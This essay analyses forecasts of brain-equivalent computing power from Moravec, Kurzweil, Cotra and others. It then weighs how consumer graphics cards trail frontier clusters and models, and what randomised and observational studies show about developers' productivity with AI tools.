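In 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 is about 3.5 million times as fast as the graphics card, whatever B is. If the card improves by 49 per cent a year and the largest cluster becomes 2.5 times as fast each year, the ratio rises by 68 per cent a year. After ten years, the largest cluster would be about 600 million times as fast as the card. The card would be more than 50 times as fast as today's and provide more than 50 times as many brain-equivalents, but it would be much further behind the frontier.

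The gap grows mainly because the buyers of clusters spend more each year, while the person in the example always spends $2,000. If performance per dollar improves equally for everyone, the ratio changes only when someone's budget does. So a chart that shows personal AI at N brains and frontier AI at a million times N largely shows the difference in how much each buyer spends.

The same reasoning suggests that the gap can't keep growing at this rate for long. Colossus 2 cost very roughly $40 billion. If budgets for its largest successors rose by 68 per cent a year, they would reach about $530 billion after five years and $7 trillion after ten.

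### Moravec's forecasts

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec reviewed how his forecasts of this kind had changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

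By the mid-1980s Moravec had raised his figure to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10^14, and lowered the price to $1,000. The new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the growth rates behind the forecast. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that last rate, he wrote, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. To support his value of B, he cited Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec assigned to a brain. He found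 it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the match does little to confirm B.

The $1,000 price came from the economic argument that a supercomputer could do much more valuable work than imitate one person, so machines with human abilities would make sense only once their hardware cost less than people do. Grace (2015), who led AI Impacts, disagreed and expected someone to build such a machine by the time it cost about $1 million. The budget works like B in the formula. If performance doubles every year, a budget a thousand times larger brings the date forward by ten years.

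### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set B at 2 × 10^16 and gave dates for both a single brain and the whole human race, which he counted as ten billion brains:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain (2 × 10^16 per second) | about 2023 | about 2037 |
| The human race (2 × 10^26 per second) | about 2049 | about 2059 |

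These dates assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years at the start, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He fitted a curve to them:

Calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives about 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and about 10^17 for 2026. It reaches an exaFLOPS for $1,000 in late 2028, by which time computing power is more than doubling every year.

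Kurzweil knew his B was uncertain, but he argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. This is true on his own curve, where a thousandfold higher B delays the first crossing by only eight or nine years. With growth of 49 per cent a year the delay is 17 years, and with 30 per cent it is 26. His confidence about the date therefore depended on his assumed growth rate, which has been the least accurate part of his forecast.

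Kurzweil had changed his forecast by his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the new one, in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. The first date is at least four years later than on his 2001 curve, and the second is a few years earlier. Performance per dollar would have to multiply by four or five every year for more than a decade to rise from the first level to the second.

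Kurzweil dated the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, to 2045, when each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason why a billion is the right number. By his figures, a year's new computers would equal the power of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he did not expect a singularity then.

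### How the forecasts have turned out

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 for $10,000 (Moravec, mid-1980s) | 2020 or 2030 | Met. By 2020 a V100 gave about 10^14 for that price |
| 10^14 for $1,000 (Moravec, 1998) | 2020s | Met in 8-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 gives about 4 × 10^14 |
| 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2010 | About three years late |
| 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 (Kurzweil, 2001) | about 2023 | Missed. At 49% a year, due about 2033 |
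| 10^17 for $1,000 (Kurzweil, 2005) | early 2030s | Open. At 49% a year, due in the late 2030s |

Kurzweil used constant dollars, and a dollar in 2001 bought nearly twice as much as it does now. The RTX 5090 therefore costs about $1,000 in 2001 dollars, but it is still about 24 times slower than his figure for one brain. On his curve, $1,000 should by now buy more than 100 times the card's computing power.

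Using 8-bit arithmetic is fair to Kurzweil, who assumed that AI would run on specialized neural-network hardware at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. It is generous to Moravec, who counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer. In 64-bit arithmetic, even a B200, which costs far more than $1,000, falls short of 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec's price trend held up well over 17 years. When Grace checked his graph in 2015, it implied a price of about $1 per gigaFLOPS (10^9 FLOP/s), and her own estimate was $3. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, that threefold difference means prices were about a year and a half behind his trend.

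His forecast for memory was much less accurate. He had observed that computers throughout history had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, because customers would spend their next dollar on whichever their machine lacked. A machine that matched the brain would therefore have 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and he got the same figure by allowing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. By his standard, the RTX 5090 has more than enough speed to match a brain but only about one three-thousandth of the memory.

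Humanlike machines may not arrive when hardware reaches the brain's estimated computing power. In 2004 Moravec noted that several supercomputers could already do more than 10^13 operations per second, the estimate he had made for the brain in the 1980s, but that none was available for robotics. Kurzweil expected that studying the brain would produce the software by the time the hardware was ready. AI Impacts points out that in 2005 he argued only that understanding of the brain grows quickly, and did not compare its pace with the hardware's.

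### A brain for everyone by 2035

In a recent version of the personal timeline, Sharma asks what it would take to give every person one brain-equivalent, which he describes as a personal AI assistant working continuously at roughly the speed of its user's own cortex. With his B of 10^16 FLOP/s, a population of ten billion would need 10^26 FLOP/s. He then calculates what share of the world's energy this would take in 2035 at three levels of computing efficiency, measured in FLOP per joule, assuming civilisation still uses 2 × 10^13 watts.

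The table extends his calculation to two other values of B.

| Scenario | FLOP per joule in 2035 | B = 10^15 | B = 10^16 | B = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10^13 | 5% of world energy | 50% | 5,000% |
| Better | 10^14 | 0.5% | 5% | 500% |
| Optimistic | 10^15 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 50% |

Lowering B by a factor of ten helps as much as moving to the next scenario. The last column also shows that giving everyone 1 exaFLOPS would take half the energy that humanity uses, even with the optimistic efficiency. At the efficiency Sharma assumes for 2026, 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would take 10^16 watts, 500 times what the world uses today.

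For comparison, data centres used about 0.24 per cent of the world's energy in 2024, and only part of that went to AI.

The scenarios follow recent trends less closely than their names suggest. Efficiency must improve by 29 per cent a year to reach 10^13 by 2035. The middle scenario requires 67 per cent a year, and the optimistic one requires efficiency to more than double every year for nine years. Shiller puts the recent rate at about 40 per cent, which would lead to 2 × 10^13 in 2035. At that efficiency, one brain-equivalent per person would use about a quarter of the world's energy, or 100 times what all data centres used in 2024.

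Sharma understates recent progress because he overstates the efficiency of the B200. He lists it at 4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule in sparse FP4, above the newer Rubin chip's 2.5 × 10^13. But a B200 performs 18 petaFLOPS on 1,000 watts, or 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so Rubin is about 40 per cent more efficient. His "Current" scenario is also inconsistent, since his projection of training computation requires about 10^14 FLOP per joule by 2035, ten times what he assumes for personal AI.

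The most questionable assumption may be that everyone's assistant runs around the clock. If each person used theirs for an hour a day, with demand spread evenly, the world would need a twenty-fourth as much hardware. On the recent trend, that would lower the hardware's share of the world's energy from a quarter to about 1 per cent. This is much less implausible, though still several times what data centres use now.

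### Dividing the world's chips by its people

Shiller instead starts from the chip industry, estimating that the world made the equivalent of about five million Blackwell chips in 2025. He then describes five scenarios for how much performance a dollar will buy and how much the world will spend, and adds up the chips still working each year. The table divides his 2050 totals by 9.7 billion, the United Nations population projection that Sharma cites.

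| Scenario | Performance per dollar | Production, by spending | World total in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Share per person (FLOP/s) | Brains per person at B = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | no change | no change | 1.03 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 0.01 |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 1.99 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times | 3.25 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3.4 |
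| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times | 3.97 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^16 | 41 |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times | 3.11 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 320 |

No scenario gives each person an exaFLOPS by 2050. The highest comes to about a third of one, and it assumes that the world spends $5 trillion a year on AI chips, roughly what it now spends on all information technology. (The starting total works out at about 2.6 petaFLOPS per chip, close to a B200's dense 16-bit rate. In 8-bit arithmetic all the shares would be nearly twice as large.)

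Shiller calls the scenarios lower bounds in one respect, because they leave out any sudden jump in hardware design and any help from AI in designing chips. They also look cautious compared with the newer growth estimate. His "rather optimistic" scenario has performance per dollar doubling six times in 15 years, a factor of 64, which matches the old rate of about 30 per cent a year. At the newer rate of 49 per cent, the factor would be about 400.

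These are shares of all the AI chips in the world, however, and most of those chips will be idle or doing something else. Shiller guesses that between 0.001 and 10 per cent of peak capacity will go to AI systems with person-like traits. In one example, he assumes that the world total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, that 0.1 per cent of it goes to such systems and that each needs 1 exaFLOPS. That would support 20,000 systems, although he writes "two thousand". If each needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the same hardware would support 20 million.

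*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a compute forecast by Romeo Dean with a much nearer horizon. He expected the world's AI hardware to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That rate is a little below the factor of 2.5 a year that Epoch AI reports for chip sales. The December 2027 total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Divided among eight billion people, it is 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, or a fortieth of a brain-equivalent if B is 10^15.

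Dean was less interested in equal shares than in a single leading company, which he expected to control 15 to 20 per cent of the total. He described what the company could do with that hardware in terms of how many copies of an AI model it could run and how fast they would be relative to human thought. This method does not require B. The forecaster has to guess how much computation a future model will need, but can at least start from existing models.

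### From running a brain to training one

All these timelines estimate when hardware will be fast enough to run something. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* that training is the harder step because it takes far more computation than running. She therefore asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone would be willing to pay for it.

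Cotra used B as one input among several. She assumed that a transformative model would run at around 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. She then used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate the total computation needed to train the model. The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The largest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the course of evolution leading to humans, about 10^41 FLOP.

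She gave these two extremes little weight. Most of it went to anchors based on how neural networks learn:

Training FLOP = FLOP for each second of running × horizon in seconds × number of training examples

The horizon is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it has done well. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might not get any for years. Cotra's horizons ranged from about a second to many years, which alone covers about nine orders of magnitude.

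An error in B also shifts the date more here than in the older timelines. A larger model takes more computation to run and needs more training examples, and Cotra's central assumption was that the number of examples grows with the model's size to the power of 0.8. Total training computation therefore grows with B to the power of 1.8. If B is 1,000 times higher, training takes about 250,000 times as much computation. At the current growth of five times a year, that delays the date by nearly eight years, compared with a little over four for a quantity that rises in proportion to B.

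Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. In his view, how much an AI system needs depends on what its designers know, and a single discovery can cut the requirement enormously. Cotra's model represents such discoveries as a smooth decline in the computation required, but Yudkowsky saw no way to forecast them. He also counted her report among a series of failed attempts that began with Moravec.

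Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors more for setting bounds than for picking out a year. If the computation required by even the more demanding anchors becomes affordable this century, that is a reason to think transformative AI will probably arrive by then, even if it works nothing like a brain. An unforeseen discovery would only bring the date forward. This answers part of the objection, because Yudkowsky's argument also implies that the high figures are more likely to be too high than too low. But it leaves the likely year open, which is most of what people want from a timeline.

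The bounds differ greatly in usefulness. Sharma puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 300 times the childhood anchor if B is 10^15 and three times if B is 10^17. On most estimates of B, then, hardware passed the lower bound some time ago. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, such a run uses 83 gigawatt-hours, about four days of Estonia's electricity.

The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP is out of reach because of the energy it would take. At today's efficiency, a training run of that size would use as much energy as the whole world uses in 160 million years. Even with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, it would use 160,000 years' worth. Growth rates don't account for this limit. At five times a year, training runs would get from 3 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP in about 21 years. Only better algorithms could bring that anchor within reach, and their progress is the part of the model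 that Yudkowsky considers impossible to forecast.

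## What brain-equivalents of hardware deliver in practice

Researchers can estimate how fast algorithms have improved, even if nobody can forecast future progress. These estimates are a useful test of brain-equivalents as a guide to ability, because the unit counts only hardware. If it were a good guide, a machine with a fixed rating would do about as well on a test this year as last year.

### The same hardware with newer software

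Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Their method treats a model's score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. They then related capability to the computation used in training:

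C = k × ln F + q

C is the model's capability and F is its training computation in FLOP. The parameter k measures how much extra computation helps, and q measures the quality of the algorithms.

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, q rose by 0.297 a year. The training computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

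exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which generation supplies k:

| Generation | k | Yearly fall in training computation needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra computation helps little, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their overall range for algorithmic progress is 1 to 50 times a year. The low end means that algorithms have not improved, while the high end means that two years of progress are worth 2,500 times as much training computation.

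These figures are for training, while a personal device mainly runs finished models. The available evidence on running costs is about prices. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces. If chips deliver 49 per cent more for the same money each year, algorithms and economic forces account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. Some of that may only be companies accepting lower profits.

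Two models from the French company Mistral show the change on a single device. Both fit on one consumer graphics card, and neither is a reasoning model, the type that writes out its steps at length before answering. Their scores come from an Epoch AI data set.

| | Mistral Small 2 | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2024 | June 2025 |
| Parameters | 22 billion | 24 billion |
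| FLOP per token | 4.4 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^10 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 38% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 53% | 68% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combined score) | 16 | 32 |

GPQA-Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The newer model scores 26 points above guessing and the older one 13. A card that runs one can run the other at nearly the same speed, and it counts as the same number of brain-equivalents whichever model it runs.

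The newer model may use more computation per answer if its answers are longer. Epoch AI found that the answers of non-reasoning models were becoming 2.2 times as long each year. If Mistral's models followed that average, the newer one does about twice as much arithmetic per answer. But Mistral gained 15 points on MMLU-Pro in nine months with hardly any change in model size, and extra arithmetic alone doesn't usually help that much. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, the version with about 33 billion parameters scored only 6 points higher than the one with about 15 billion.

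A FLOP/s rating indicates how fast a machine could run a given model, but not how good the model is, which depends on when and how it was trained. "A personal AI of 1,000 brain-equivalents" would have been a less capable assistant in 2024 than in 2026. If B depends on the software people can produce, a value from a few years ago is already out of date.

### How far a graphics card trails the frontier

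Comparing a personal machine with the largest clusters is a harder test. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the best models overall.

Epoch AI first calculated how large a model a graphics card's memory can hold. With parameters stored in about 4 bits each and room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, the limit is roughly 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then collected the scores of the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) below these limits. For each measure, it fitted one trend line to these small models and another to frontier models, then calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

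| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a reasoning model from LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

The three shorter lags aren't independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, the only measure based on user preferences, is consistent with this. However, an owner who accepts slower or rougher answers can fit a somewhat larger model on the card.

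As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had newer estimates for open models of any size, but not for those that run on consumer hardware. Open models of any size trailed the best closed models by four months on average from January 2026. The lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Models that fit on a graphics card are a subset of open models, so their lag on the same measure can't be shorter.

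Colossus 2 has about 3.5 million times the rating of an RTX 5090. If the card that a fixed budget buys improves by 49 per cent a year, it will take about 38 years to reach Colossus 2's current rating. But if the lag between the best models and those that run on such a card holds, the card that the same budget buys in about a year will run models as good as today's best.

This is partly because no user's copy of a model occupies a whole cluster. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K2's trillion parameters fit in the memory of one server with eight B200 chips. That server has about 43 times the card's rating, and Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 80,000 such servers.

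Extra computation also has diminishing returns. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, capability grows with the logarithm of training computation, so ten times as much adds about 0.39 units. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, which makes a tenfold difference in training computation worth roughly eight months. By the same equation, a lag of 6 to 12 months is what one would expect from a model trained with current algorithms but 5 to 26 times less computation. (The uncertainty in k applies here too.)

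Most importantly, the card's figure in brain-equivalents leaves out the data centre that trained the model it runs. At its full 8-bit rate, the card would need 11 years to perform the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, and about 11,000 years for one of the largest training runs of 2026.

Small models can also learn directly from large ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Qwen2.5 32B that it had trained on answers from its much larger model, R1. The DeepSeek version scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47 for Alibaba's version of the same size. It reasons at length before answering, so some of the gain comes from extra computation on the owner's device.

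Ahn (2026), in *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects companies to keep training the core models in data centres while people adapt them on their own devices. A device might adjust a small part of a model to its owner's habits, or look things up in the owner's files. Both take far less computation than the original training.

### What the larger hardware buys

A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, its frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 12 months is 7 to 14 points. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

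Those 8 points would take nearly seven months to gain at the average rate, but the measured lag is four months. A likely reason is that the best closed models improve in jumps. An open model may match a closed model from four months earlier just after a much better closed model has come out, so the lag looks short even though the gap in ability is large.

Ho and colleagues also translated capability into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Their fit implies that this length grows 2.8-fold with six months of frontier progress and 7.6-fold with a year. A year-old model could be useless for carrying out a long project, but someone who wants letters rewritten may not notice the difference.

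Large hardware can also run many copies of a model at once. A model with 24 billion parameters needs about 4.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens per second. At 11 per cent utilisation, which the B200 reached when serving 84 users, Colossus 2 could run about 70 million copies at that speed. An RTX 5090 can write about 140 tokens per second for one user with a 4-bit version of such a model, and more in total if it handles several tasks at once. The ratio between two machines' ratings is therefore a much better guide to how much work they can do with the same model than to how good that work will be.

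Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the hardware to supply them. Shiller, who looks as far ahead as 2050, expects people's interest and comfort to limit the number of person-like AI systems more than computing power does. He thinks that if computing becomes plentiful, people may use large numbers of these systems, each adding only a little to a big project.

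Longer reasoning is another use for the extra capacity. By August 2025, some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, and the average for such models was growing fivefold each year. A graphics card that generates 140 tokens per second takes more than two minutes to write an answer of that length. The intermediate results also fill about 15 gigabytes of the card's memory instead of 6 or 7. On an RTX 5090, this reduces the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion, so the owner has to choose between a larger model and longer reasoning. A data centre can avoid this choice by using more chips.

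### What users gain

More capable software doesn't necessarily make its user more productive. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, as the programmer Simon Willison describes. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

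The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. For 47 new recruits, the gain was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to speed in either group.

METR doesn't trust the second trial's estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks the true gain is probably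 larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Studies of ordinary work avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main program.

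The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues' main estimate is that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. It comes from comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the gain because it grows with use.

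The extra work doesn't seem to be padding. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and pull requests for new features increased faster than the total. But developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure what the code is worth. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

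Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later stages of the production process in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how output changed after developers had adopted all three types of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

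| Measure | Output with AI relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps increased in four app marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months didn't. This study isn't randomised either. It measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

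Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks at the stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that one stage of production follows the standard formula for that elasticity, with equal weights:

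Output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent, but if H stays fixed, increasing A without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. This example assumes equal weights, but a low elasticity limits what more computing can add whatever the weights are. If agents take over more of the human stages, the formula no longer describes the work, and the limit rises.

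None of these studies measures gain per FLOP/s, so none can show what a person would gain from ten or a thousand more brain-equivalents. The closest available figure is spending per developer at the company that He and colleagues studied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. If that relationship held generally, spending ten times as much would go with about 1.5 times as many pull requests. But dollars are a poor measure of computation when models and prices are changing, and the spending figure leaves out Cursor, another tool the developers used for most of the period. The most productive developers may also have spent more because they had more to do.

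### Ten bits per second

People's own speed may limit how much AI work they can direct or absorb. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. For typing, the calculation is:

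bits per second = characters per second × bits per character

English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A very fast typist, at ten characters per second, produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for other activities, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube among the activities they averaged. The senses take in far more. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye each supply about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second.

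Older experiments also found fairly steady rates. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so people gained information at a constant rate. Paul Fitts later found much the same for reaching movements.

Zheng and Meister expected many readers to object to the figure, which depends on what one counts. Pressing a key harder, blinking or twitching a muscle adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Counting everything the brain does to control the body would give a much higher figure. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended work such as judging a design, where nobody can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A low output rate doesn't imply a low B, just as a spike that conveys one bit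 can take thousands of FLOPs to predict.

Still, 10 bits per second is a useful rough guide to reading speed. At one bit per character and about four characters per token, it equals 2.5 tokens per second. The DGX Spark, a quarter of a brain-equivalent at a B of 10^15, generates 3.9 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, faster than its owner can absorb every word. More hardware could still help by producing a better answer of the same length, or by doing work that the owner never reads.

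Giving instructions is less of a constraint than checking the results, because one sentence can start hours of work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so the company seems to have avoided a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.
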